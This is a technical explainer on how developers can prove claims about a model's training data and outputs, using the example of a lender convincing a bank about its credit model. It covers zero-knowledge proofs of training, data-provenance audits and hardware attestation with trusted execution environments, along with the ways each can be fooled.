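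The lender with two files can't meet all the conditions, because the same D appears in three of them. If it uses the balanced file as D, training gives a different model from the one in C_M. If it uses the file with 80% men, p(D) is out of range. With retraining on secret-shared data, the bank had to decide whether the retrained model was close enough to the one on sale. C_M removes that problem, because a bank that buys the model can ask the lender to open C_M and check that the weights match the ones it bought.

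Soundness here means that, except with negligible probability, a prover who convinces the bank must know values that meet every condition. It doesn't rule out invented records, or false entries in a sex column that the model doesn't use.

A lender that picks the seed r freely can train 200 models and keep its favourite. If r can contain starting weights, the lender can also start from a model trained on older records. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the trainer commits to the records first and then takes their order from a public source of timestamped random bits. Training starts from random weights or a public model. A lender that dislikes the result could presumably commit again and wait for new bits, so the bank would want to know how many times the lender had tried.

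### From a gradient step to equations

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For a record with inputs x and outcome y (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), one training step is

score = w · x

q = sigmoid(score)

w′ = w − η(q − y)x

Here w holds the weights, η is the learning rate, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. For a batch of 64 records, the program averages the changes. A typical proof system can only add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the lender has to rewrite each line in that form.

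Fractions become fixed-point numbers, as they did under secret sharing, so the lender has to divide by the scale after each multiplication. The proof system can't divide, but it can check a division. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the lender supplies b and a remainder s that satisfy

2a + c = 2cb + s, with 0 ≤ s < 2c

In the example of 1.50 times 0.25, a is 3,750 and the scale c is 100. The left side is then 7,600, so b is 38 and s is 0. The result is 38 on any processor. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest number, instead of always towards zero, improved accuracy by up to 11%. Training changes the weights by tiny amounts, and rounding towards zero erases every change smaller than one unit.

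The limits on b and s matter because the arithmetic is modular. Suppose the prime is 101 and the lender must divide 1 by 3, rounding down. The right answer is 0, remainder 1. But 3 × 34 is 102, which is 1 modulo 101, so a cheating lender could enter 34, remainder 0. Requiring the quotient to be below 32 prevents this, because no product can then reach the prime. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues warn in *ZKBoost* (2026) that a prover can use such overflows to pass off a model that the training program didn't produce, and that earlier proofs of training had soundness gaps.

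#### Sums of products

Most of the work in training a neural network consists of matrix products, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, like the score above. The sum-check protocol lets the bank verify a long sum without computing it. Suppose a record has inputs 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 1, so the score is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. The lender draws a straight line through the inputs, a(t) = 2 + t, which gives 2 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1. It does the same for the weights with b(t) = 4 − 3t. Then it sends the bank the product of the two lines:

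g(t) = a(t) · b(t) = 8 − 2t − 3t²

The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 3 = 11. It then picks a random t, say 5, and checks that g(5), which is −77, equals a(5) · b(5) = 7 × (−11). A lender that claimed a score of 12 would have to send a different polynomial, and two different quadratics agree at at most two points. Real systems choose t from a range that can exceed 10⁷⁰ values, so the bank would almost certainly catch the lie.

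A sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds of this kind, each halving the number of terms. The bank checks a whole matrix product by combining the rows and columns at random and testing one sum. An error in any entry would almost certainly change the result. The lender proves the values of a and b at the random point by opening its commitments there. The plain protocol leaks some information about the data, so zero-knowledge versions hide the lender's messages behind commitments too.

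#### Functions in a table

Additions and multiplications are a poor fit for a sigmoid. The lender and the bank instead agree on a table of every allowed input with its output, and the lender proves that each pair it used appears in the table. Let s₁, s₂, … be the pairs it used, each written as a single number, let t₁, t₂, … be the table entries, and let mⱼ be the number of times it used tⱼ. The bank picks a random β, and the lender shows that

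Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

If the table contains 3, 5 and 7 and the lender used 3, 7 and 3, both sides equal 2/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 7). If the lender had used a 4, the left side would contain 1/(β + 4). No table entry produces that fraction, so the two sides would differ for almost every β.

More precise numbers need larger tables. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved training steps for MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network, one image at a time. At a scale of 2¹², each image took 47.5 seconds to prove. Every extra bit nearly doubled the time, up to 328.3 seconds at 2¹⁵. Verification took about 10 milliseconds in each case.

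### Chaining the steps

A proof for one step shows that a batch turned one set of weights into the next, and the lender needs proofs for all the steps. Sending a separate proof for each step gets unwieldy. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) reports proofs for steps of linear and logistic regression on credit-card default data, with up to 23 features and batches of up to 256 records. With the most features and the largest batches, a step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to verify, and its proof was about 80 KB. The lender's 100 passes over 100,000 records, in batches of 256, take 39,100 steps. The proofs would take about 33 hours to produce and would total 3.1 GB, and the bank would spend more than five hours checking them.

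Recursive proofs solve the bank's part of this problem. Checking a proof is a computation, so the lender can prove that it checked one. After the first step, each proof covers its own step and a successful check of the previous proof, so the bank checks only the last one.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, called Kaizen. The test case was VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 images per iteration. Proving one iteration took 15 minutes (22 in an earlier version of the paper). The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many iterations it covers.

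The prover's work still grows with the number of iterations. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 iterations would take about 2.9 years to prove. With 16 records per iteration, they would make only 16 passes over a file of 100,000 records. The lender could train first and then split the proof among many machines, because it would already know the weights before and after each iteration. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

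### Proofs for models that lenders use

A credit model is usually much smaller than VGG-11. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, a larger dataset than the lender's. For the rounding, the prover simulates a multi-party computation, commits to what each simulated party would have seen, and reveals a few of these views, which the verifier picks at random. Short proofs cover the arithmetic, including multiplication, which keeps the full proof under 350 MB, less than a tenth of the size of the data.

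The prover needed 518 seconds for the part of the proof that depends on the model and 3,690 seconds to check the data, about 70 minutes in total, plus some preparation that Garg and colleagues didn't time. Ordinary training took about 1 second, so the proof took more than 4,000 times as long. The same training took 11.5 seconds in the proof's own number system, and the proof took about 370 times as long as that. The data checks don't depend on the model, so the lender could reuse them when training a second model on the same file or proving a property of the file, such as the share of women.

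For tables of customer data, many companies prefer XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It builds the trees in order, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Repeating this in zero knowledge would be expensive, because the prover would have to sort the records into branches without revealing where any record went. Melissaris and colleagues avoid the repetition by starting from the finished trees:

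1. The prover sends every record through every tree and notes which leaf it reaches. This gives the model's errors before and after each tree.
2. For each tree, it adds up these errors from the leaves towards the root, grouped by ranges of each input.
3. It shows that no other split would have scored better at any branch, and that the value in each leaf follows from the totals.

The trees can go through the last two steps in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes exactly when it is the one their training program would have produced, so the lender proves the full statement M = Train(D). Their training program uses no random seed, so the data and the published settings determine the model, and the lender can't get a different one by rerunning the program.

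They tested the method on three datasets, one of them about credit defaults. The fixed-point version of XGBoost came within 1% of the standard version's accuracy. On random forests, a simpler model made of trees, the proof ran 3 to 6 times as fast as it did in an earlier system that revealed the shape of the trees. But the two parties run the protocol together, so the lender would have to repeat it for every bank.

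Checking the finished model can also help with regression. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proofs that follow the whole training process need work in proportion to the number of iterations, and they propose checking the final weights instead. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so in principle a lender could prove that its weights are very close to that solution, however it trained the model.

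### Fine-tuning a language model

No such shortcut exists for large neural networks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proving their training is so slow. AI processors are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs can use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including the gradients, and these values take up far more memory than the model.

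Researchers have therefore concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step covers one piece of text and includes the prediction, the gradients and the update. When Xia and colleagues ran the same system on a 13-billion-parameter model with texts of 2,048 tokens, one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics processor has. At that speed, one pass over the 6,500 medical conversations that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments would take about 25 days.

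*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step for texts of the same length, depending on the number of added weights. It combines the steps into one proof. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Xia and colleagues note that the paper gives no model size, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a better method.

The table compares the published figures. The hardware and security levels differ, so only large differences mean much.

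| Source | What the proof covers | Proving time | Size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, whole run | 70 minutes | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| Sharma | Logistic regression, one step | About 3 seconds | 80 KB | 0.5 seconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, any number of iterations | 15 minutes per iteration | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA on 3 to 13 billion parameters, one step | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
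| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, whole run | 17 or 31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 seconds |

The reported verification times for single LoRA steps may be too low. Xia and colleagues found that verification took 14 to 31% as long as proving in the same system. At that rate, verifying the step that took 327 seconds to prove would take at least 46 seconds.

A proof of fine-tuning also covers only the fine-tuning. The frozen weights come from an earlier run on other data, and proving that run is not yet practical. Xia and colleagues report that a proven LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one. At that ratio, the four-week OPEN-1B run would take about 77 years on its 48 processors, and the ratio would probably be higher for full training because no weights stay fixed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving how a finished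 model scores on chosen text, which is a claim about the model rather than its training.

### One training proof, many questions

ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, separates the training proof from the audits, so a lender that has paid for one training proof can use it for more than one audit. The trainer first publishes commitments to every record and to the final weights, with a proof that training on the records produced the weights. Later, anyone can propose an audit function F(D, M). If the trainer agrees, it computes F, publishes the answer, and proves that the answer came from the committed data and weights.

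For the lender's claim, F would be

F(D, M) = 1 if 45,000 ≤ f(x₁) + … + f(x₁₀₀,₀₀₀) ≤ 55,000, and 0 otherwise

As before, f(x) is 1 for a woman's record and 0 for any other. The new proof has to show that the 100,000 records match their commitments, that f is 1 or 0 for each record, and that the sum is in range. It doesn't repeat any training. Matching the records to their commitments would probably take most of the time, since the sum is trivial to compute.

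A year later, the supervisor could ask whether at least 10% of the records describe women over 50. It could also ask about the weights, for example whether the model approves similar shares of the men and women in the file. Each answer reveals a little more about the data, so the lender would still need a limit on the number of questions.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. They also considered secure multi-party computation, and estimated that protecting it against malicious parties could take up to 5 petabytes of communication for a network with eight layers. They acknowledge that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data poisoning, where someone plants harmful records in the training data. Poisoned data can still meet a distribution requirement, such as a set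 share of women.

### Leaving out the training steps

A training proof doesn't show where the records came from. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses this question. In its main example, a doctor asks a language model about a hospital's patients and wants to verify that the answer draws on the hospital's approved data. An authority signs information about the dataset, the developer commits to the model's weights, and a zero-knowledge proof links the answer, the model and the signed dataset. The proof takes less than a second to produce because it doesn't cover the individual training steps.

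This replaces M = Train(D, r) in the full statement above with a weaker link between C_D and C_M. Namazi and colleagues describe that link as a statistical guarantee that the developer must have used the claimed data somewhere in training to arrive at these weights. Even if the guarantee holds, the verifier doesn't learn which training program ran, with what settings, how often it used each record, or whether it used other data. The lender could train on 400,000 older records, most of them about men, add a short pass over a signed and balanced file, and truthfully say that the model had been exposed to that file.

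Namazi and colleagues go further in places, writing that users can verify that an answer could only have come from a model trained on approved data. That would require proof that no unapproved data played a part, and showing that the model was exposed to approved data doesn't prove this. The link doesn't cover the share of women either. The authority could state the share in what it signs, but the bank would then be relying on the authority's count.

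Sharma keeps the training proof and adds the check on the records' origin. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records in advance, and the company's proof shows which training records are among them. Each record adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, so 100,000 records add 2 GB and 7.5 minutes. The training proof and the origin check use different commitments to the data, and the protocol assumes, without proving it, that both contain the same records. A company could therefore use stolen records in the training proof and harmless ones in the origin check.

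### Proofs that allow for rounding

All of these proofs require the lender to train in fixed-point or similar arithmetic, or to redo the run that way, because the proof has to match the calculation exactly. A proof that accepted small errors could cover a model the lender had already trained in ordinary floating point.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) develops proofs of this kind. If C(x) is the exact result of a calculation and y is the prover's answer, the verifier uses two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. It accepts an honest prover whenever |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, and it rejects any prover with high probability when |y − C(x)| > Δ. The proof therefore limits how far the answer can be from the exact result, whereas a conventional proof only shows that one particular rounded calculation was done correctly.

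Tolerance makes cheating easier to hide. Sum-check works because a wrong polynomial is almost never exactly right at a random point, but it can easily be nearly right. An error of t², for instance, is only 0.0001 at t = 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.001 would let it through. A dishonest prover can also shrink its error a little in each round. Bitan and colleagues had already controlled this for sum-check on its own. Das and colleagues extend the method to calculations with many layers by taking all random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can bound the errors. They set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the answer stays detectable in every later check.

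So far, this hasn't reduced the computation needed to prove floating-point training. The results are theorems about how the required computation and precision grow, not measured running times. For a calculation with S operations, the prover needs on the order of S log S operations to produce its messages, and the precision the theorems require grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A training run has very many layers, since each of the lender's 156,000 steps starts from the result of the one before. The method also covers only additions and multiplications, so a sigmoid would need an approximation.

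The lender could prove each step separately to keep the calculations shallow, but each step could then be off by almost Δ. Proof-of-learning has the same weakness. Over many steps, a lender that chose its errors deliberately could presumably steer the model a long way.

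## Having the hardware measure data and training

With a trusted execution environment, the processor signs a record of the training run as it happens, so nobody has to prove afterwards that the arithmetic was done correctly. The lender can train in ordinary floating point, and the bank doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, because the record contains the hash of the resulting model. But the lender can't get such a record for a model it has already trained outside the environment, and would have to train again inside it.

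### From loading the program to checking the signature

Suppose the lender wants to attest the share of women in its file with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a region of memory called an enclave. Remote attestation then works as follows:

1. The lender loads a counting program into an enclave, and the processor hashes the contents of the enclave's memory.
2. The program reads the lender's file and hashes it, then counts the women and hashes the result.
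3. The program hands these hashes to the processor, which puts them in a report next to the hash of the program. The program can't alter the hash of its own code.
4. A separate enclave supplied by Intel, the quoting enclave, signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The signed report is called a quote.
5. The bank checks the signature against Intel's certificates. It looks up the program's hash in a list of programs that somebody has examined, and it checks that the result it received matches the hash in the quote.

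The report passes through software that the lender controls before it reaches the quoting enclave, so the processor adds a message authentication code. This is a tag computed from the whole report and a secret key inside the chip. The quoting enclave recomputes the tag and signs the report only if the two tags match.

The bank learns the count and the file's hash but sees no records. Anyone with Intel's certificates can check the same quote, so the lender can produce it once and publish it.

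### Four enclaves for a model card

In LAMINATOR, their system for checkable model cards, Duddu and colleagues use a separate enclave for each kind of claim:

- The dataset enclave signs a statistic of a file together with the file's hash.
- The training enclave trains a model and signs the hashes of the data, the architecture, the settings and the finished model.
- The metric enclave runs a model on a test file and signs its score for accuracy, fairness or robustness.
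- The inference enclave signs the hashes of one input, the model and the output.

Each enclave runs a short Python script that takes the measurement, and a developer can attest to a new property by writing a new script. The dataset enclave publishes the statistic itself, so the bank would learn that 48.2% of the records describe women. A lender that wanted to hide the exact figure would need a script that returns only pass or fail.

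The enclave's hash covers the script, the machine-learning library PyTorch and every other file the program depends on. The program reads each input file only once, hashing it as it copies it into protected memory, so the lender can't swap the file between the hashing and the training. The bank's software has a template for each program that lists the claims a quote from that program can support. A quote from the counting program therefore can't support a claim about accuracy.

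Duddu and colleagues tested this on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, using models with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Signing took 17 to 32 milliseconds regardless of the job's size, while hashing took longer for larger files. Attesting a distribution added 0.36% to the running time for the census records and 2.05% for the photographs. Attesting training added at most 0.32%, and attesting accuracy added at most 0.35%.

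The percentages depend heavily on what else the program does. With the census records, preparing the data took nearly all of the 10-second baseline. Counting the men and women took 4 milliseconds, and attesting the result took 36. That is still very little time for 24,000 records, and far less than any cryptographic count takes.

Attesting a single answer from a model added between 39% and 3,955% to the time taken, because the answer itself takes so little time. In the worst case, the model needed 0.75 milliseconds to answer and the attestation took another 30 milliseconds. To reduce this, the enclave can create its own signing key when it starts, get one quote for that key, and then sign each answer in software. By the researchers' timings, this cuts the added time to between 17% and 117%.

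All these figures compare an enclave with attestation to one without it, so they exclude the overhead of the enclave itself. They were also measured on a CPU, without a GPU. Training a network of 2 million parameters on 37,500 film reviews took 59 hours. Attestation added an eighth of a second, but if a developer had to give up GPUs to get it, training would take much longer.

The lender wouldn't mind the training time. The smallest census model trained for five passes in about a second. At that rate, 100 passes over 100,000 records would take about 80 seconds.

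### Data on a disk that the prover controls

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models, which need both graphics processors and more data than protected memory can hold. Three of the five researchers also worked on LAMINATOR. PAL\*M protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and connects it to an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in confidential mode.

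The graphics processor signs its own report about its firmware and configuration, and the two sides exchange keys for a secure connection. The final quote includes this report, so the bank would notice it was missing if the lender used an ordinary graphics processor. The bank has to check evidence from two manufacturers, normally through two services, although Intel and NVIDIA now offer a combined one.

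Measuring the data is harder because a large text corpus stays on a disk that the lender controls. If the program hashed the corpus first and read it again for training, the lender could replace records in between. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it for training.

An ordinary hash doesn't work for that, because it depends on the order of the records, and training programs usually read them in random order. Hashing A, then B, then C gives a different value from hashing B, then C, then A. Each run would produce a different hash, and the bank couldn't check it against a known value for the corpus.

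Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which depends on which records the program read and how often, but not on their order. The program turns each record into a number with a hash function h and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime:

MSH = h(x₁) · h(x₂) · … · h(xₙ)

Suppose the prime is 11 and three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105, which is 6 modulo 11. Reading them in the order 7, 3, 5 gives the same result, because 7 × 3 is 21, or 10 modulo 11, and 10 × 5 is 50, or 6 modulo 11. If the lender replaces the record whose hash is 5 with one whose hash is 4, the product is 84, or 7 modulo 11, and the bank sees that the data have changed. The program needs to store only the running product, however large the corpus is.

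With a prime as small as 11, the lender could easily find other records that multiply to 6. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime. Finding substitute records is then as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do for suitable primes of that size.

Because the product ignores order, the lender can change the order of training without being detected. If the program requests record 1 and then record 2, the disk can return them in reverse. The product stays the same, but the order of training can affect how fairly the model treats different groups. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the position that the program requested. Suppose "record A at position 1" has the hash 3 and "record B at position 2" has the hash 5. If the disk swaps the records, the hashes are instead those of "B at 1" and "A at 2", perhaps 8 and 2. With the third record unchanged, the product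 becomes 8 × 2 × 7 = 112, or 2 modulo 11, instead of 6.

The program has to read every record exactly once for the result to match the reference value. A program that needs only part of a corpus can use a hash tree instead, but this requires several hashes per record. If an outside organization has published an ordinary hash of the corpus, PAL\*M can compute both kinds of hash and attest that they come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels.

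PAL\*M also attests fine-tuning, in which case the quote contains the hash of the model the developer started from. A lender that had started from weights trained on its 400,000 older records would have to show that earlier model's hash.

### What the measuring costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each operation with the data in protected memory and with the data on disk. The table gives the extra time as a share of the total.

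| Operation | Data in memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an attribute distribution for BookCorpus | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus for training | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Scoring the same models on a multiple-choice test | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |

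The 42.5% figure understates the delay because it gives the added time as a share of the longer time. The job took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. The 2.3% figure for fine-tuning may be slightly too high, because the printed times for that model, Phi-4-Mini, give only 1.4%. The next highest figure is 2.1%.

The overhead differs so much because the multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record. Computing the distribution takes about 2 milliseconds per record, so hashing more than doubles the work, although some of it runs in parallel with other tasks. Training GPT-2 takes about 42 milliseconds per record and fine-tuning takes 200 to 400, so hashing adds little to the work.

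With hardware, attesting to the distribution can have a higher relative overhead than attesting to training, the reverse of the cryptographic methods. But the developer has to attest to the distribution only once for each dataset, however many models it trains on that dataset. A version of the multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time by 47%, but its running time depends on the data, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

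Processing a billion documents at 2.5 milliseconds each would take 29 days on one processor core, or about 22 hours on 32 cores if the work divides evenly. The lender's file fits in memory and needs only an ordinary hash.

When a finished model answered questions, the share was 46 to 66% for a single question but 4 to 11% for a session of 50. As with LAMINATOR, the baseline already runs on protected hardware, so these figures exclude the overhead of that protection.

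### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks among all the sequences of messages an attacker could send. The attacker in their model controls the disk, the network and the software that manages the virtual machines. They modelled data in memory and on disk, each with public and secret results.

In all four cases, Tamarin confirmed that the signing keys stay secret and that an accepted quote comes from a virtual machine with the stated software. It also confirmed that the quoting enclave signed the report only after checking its tag, and that the result is the output of the stated operation on the stated input.

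The model describes the protocol rather than the Python code. It represents training as an abstract function, so the proof would also hold for a program that counted the wrong column. It treats the virtual machine and its graphics processor as a single trusted unit and assumes that the program asks for records in numerical order. A proof by hand covers other orders and shows that a disk could return a wrong record unnoticed only if somebody had found two different collections with the same multiset hash.

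The model also doesn't account for someone guessing the number of women and checking the guess against its hash. If the lender wants to keep that number secret, its quote should contain a commitment to the number instead of a plain hash.

### Runs on many machines

The GPT-2 run used one graphics processor for about seven hours, while frontier developers train on many thousands at once. PAL\*M also assumes that the model's weights fit in the graphics processor's memory. The processor in the experiments has 94 GB, enough for 47 billion parameters at two bytes each, but training also needs memory for gradients and other values.

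The data hash is easy to compute across several machines, because each can hash its own share of the records and the verifier can multiply the results. In the earlier example, a machine that read the records with hashes 3 and 5 would report 4, and a machine that read the record with hash 7 would report 7. The product is 28, which is 6 modulo 11, as before.

The training itself is harder to attest. Machines in a large run exchange gradients at every step, so one machine running the wrong program could affect the whole model. A verifier would have to check quotes from all of them, establish that they took part in the same run, and confirm that nobody altered the messages between them, even though machines fail and restart during a long run. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested distributed training to future work and name corrupted machines and the complexity of verification as open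 problems. Their measurements support attesting a fine-tuning run on a single server, but they don't show that a developer could attest the pretraining of a frontier model.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that encrypt the links between several graphics processors as well as the link to the main processor. A training run that fits in one such system could stay inside the protected area throughout, but a run across thousands of systems would still need a protocol to join them.

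Another approach leaves the graphics processors unprotected and uses enclaves only to check their work. In AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company fine-tunes a model and commits to hashes of the state at the boundaries between blocks of the computation. A client can later choose some blocks for an enclave on the company's side to recompute. This resembles the spot checks on training transcripts, except that an enclave replaces the auditor, so no outsider sees the records or the weights.

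*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies a similar idea to differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. The enclave keeps the model and generates the noise. It sends the heavy gradient calculations to an untrusted graphics processor and checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them. Both designs suit hardware that developers already own. Like other spot checks, they can miss small changes, and they presumably need some tolerance for rounding differences.

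### What the bank has to trust

A quote can be trusted only if its signing key is secure. Intel certifies the keys used to sign quotes, and NVIDIA does the same for its graphics processors. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign a report about a training run that never took place.

The bank also relies on the manufacturers' firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in the firmware of SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX, that could let the machine's administrator compromise the integrity of a protected virtual machine. A firmware update fixes the flaw, but a lender administers its own server and might prefer not to install the update. The bank should therefore check the version information in the quote and refuse outdated firmware.

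The program's hash identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. Duddu and colleagues note that an attestation can confirm that a developer used differential privacy, but not that the implementation was free of errors. Somebody has to read the counting script and check that it counts women. With SGX, the hash also covers PyTorch and its supporting files, and with TDX it covers an entire operating system. Few banks could examine all that themselves, so most would depend on an endorser who publishes a list of acceptable hashes. The endorser would have to update the list after every security patch, an inconvenience that Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out in 2004.

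PAL\*M's security analysis excludes side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or memory access patterns. Manufacturers leave much of this problem to programmers. In its response to *TDXRay*, a study of such signals on Intel's TDX, AMD said the techniques were already known and outside SEV-SNP's stated protections, and recommended that developers write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. For a training attestation, a leaked signing key would be a serious problem, but leaked records matter less than usual because the lender owns the machine and already knows its own data.

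The analysis also excludes physical attacks, such as tampering with the connection to the memory chips or swapping the graphics processor. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat Intel's and AMD's current trusted execution environments, and through them the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors (reported by SecurityWeek).

Intel replied that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, which offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access. It doesn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel repeated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the researchers extended their work to newer memory. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory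 Bus Interposition* (2025). It did, however, release firmware updates in December 2025 for another problem that requires physical access, which its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists as an additional layer of defence.

Intel suggests two precautions. The first is to use the cryptographic integrity mode on recent processors, which detects some kinds of interference with memory. Intel says only that this mode can provide additional protection against one of the published types of attack. Intel (2026) also describes a logical integrity mode for TDX, so the bank would want to know which mode the lender's machine was using. The second precaution is for owners to demonstrate which machines they control, so that a verifier can judge how well those machines are guarded.

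### When the prover owns the machines

A quote identifies a processor and its software but doesn't show where the processor is. *Mind the Gap*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, points out that an operator could produce a valid attestation on a server in a basement. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that a verifier has to evaluate a machine's surroundings separately from its attestation.

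These environments were built for a different situation. Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes how they separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer secures it, and a customer controls the data. The customer relies on the chip to keep the cloud company from reading the data. The cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers, and doing so could damage its reputation.

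A lender with its own server room runs the chip, controls the data, and is the party the bank is checking. It can attack the machine unobserved for as long as it likes, and it profits if the attack succeeds. With an extracted signing key, it could produce a quote for any file and any model without running the training program. The bank's check would pass every time because the signature would be genuine, whereas a statistical test that the lender has learned to fool might still catch it occasionally.

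One remedy is to link the quote to a physical location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence from two independent sources, the processor's manufacturer and the data centre's owner. The owner's evidence could come from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip in the server. A simpler version is already available for Google's cloud. Each TDX quote comes with a certificate containing a number that identifies the host machine, and Flashbots describes a public registry where a verifier can check whether that number belongs to Google.

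The lender could therefore rent a registered machine for its short training run. The bank would no longer have to trust the lender with the hardware, but it would have to trust the cloud company not to help the lender cheat, much as it had to trust the two companies that counted secret-shared records.

This doesn't work for a developer that trains in its own data centres. If Google attested a model it had trained on its own servers, the registry would only confirm that the machine belonged to the prover. An outside party would have to control access to the servers, or seal them before the run and inspect the seals afterwards. A bank might accept the risk that a small lender will attack its own server to pass a check on a credit model. A government checking a frontier developer would have less reason to accept that risk, because the developer has skilled engineers, unlimited access to its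 machines and far more to gain.

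## What attesting a model's outputs proves about its training

Answering a question takes far less computation than training a model, so a developer can attest to a model's outputs much more easily than to its training. An output attestation supports either the claim that a particular reply came from a committed model or the claim that a committed model reaches a stated score on a test. Neither claim is about the training data, though a verifier might still hope to learn something about the data from the outputs.

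### Proving that a reply came from the model

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant and wants to show that the refusal came from the model behind its published commitment, C_M. If x is the applicant's data and y the decision, the lender proves that it knows a model M and a random string ρ that satisfy two conditions:

- C_M = Com(M; ρ)
- y = M(x)

The applicant learns nothing about the weights but can be sure that the lender didn't use last year's model.

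This proof is small for a credit model and very large for a language model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Like the training proofs, it uses sum-check for matrix products and tables for other functions. The main obstacle was softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by exponentiating every score and dividing each result by the total of the results. A table for the whole function would need an entry for every possible list of scores.

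Sun and colleagues get around this with two properties of exponentials. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the shares unchanged, so the prover subtracts whatever number makes the exponentials add up to 1, and the proof checks the total instead of a division. The prover also splits each score into digits. For a score of −3.47,

e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) · e^(−0.4) · e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.0498 · 0.6703 · 0.9324 ≈ 0.0311

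Three tables with ten entries each can then replace one table with 1,000. The real system uses five tables of 65,536 entries.

With the largest model and a text of 2,048 tokens, the prover needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to produce the proof. The verifier needed about 4 seconds. Later papers make the method look much slower. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats both figures. Both papers multiply the published times by 2,000, but the prover commits to a model only once, and the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens.

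In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary 16-core processor to generate a proof of a pass through GPT-2. They suggest that regulators could query a service anonymously and demand proofs for some of the answers, with penalties if the provider can't supply them. The provider would then have to prove only a few of its replies.

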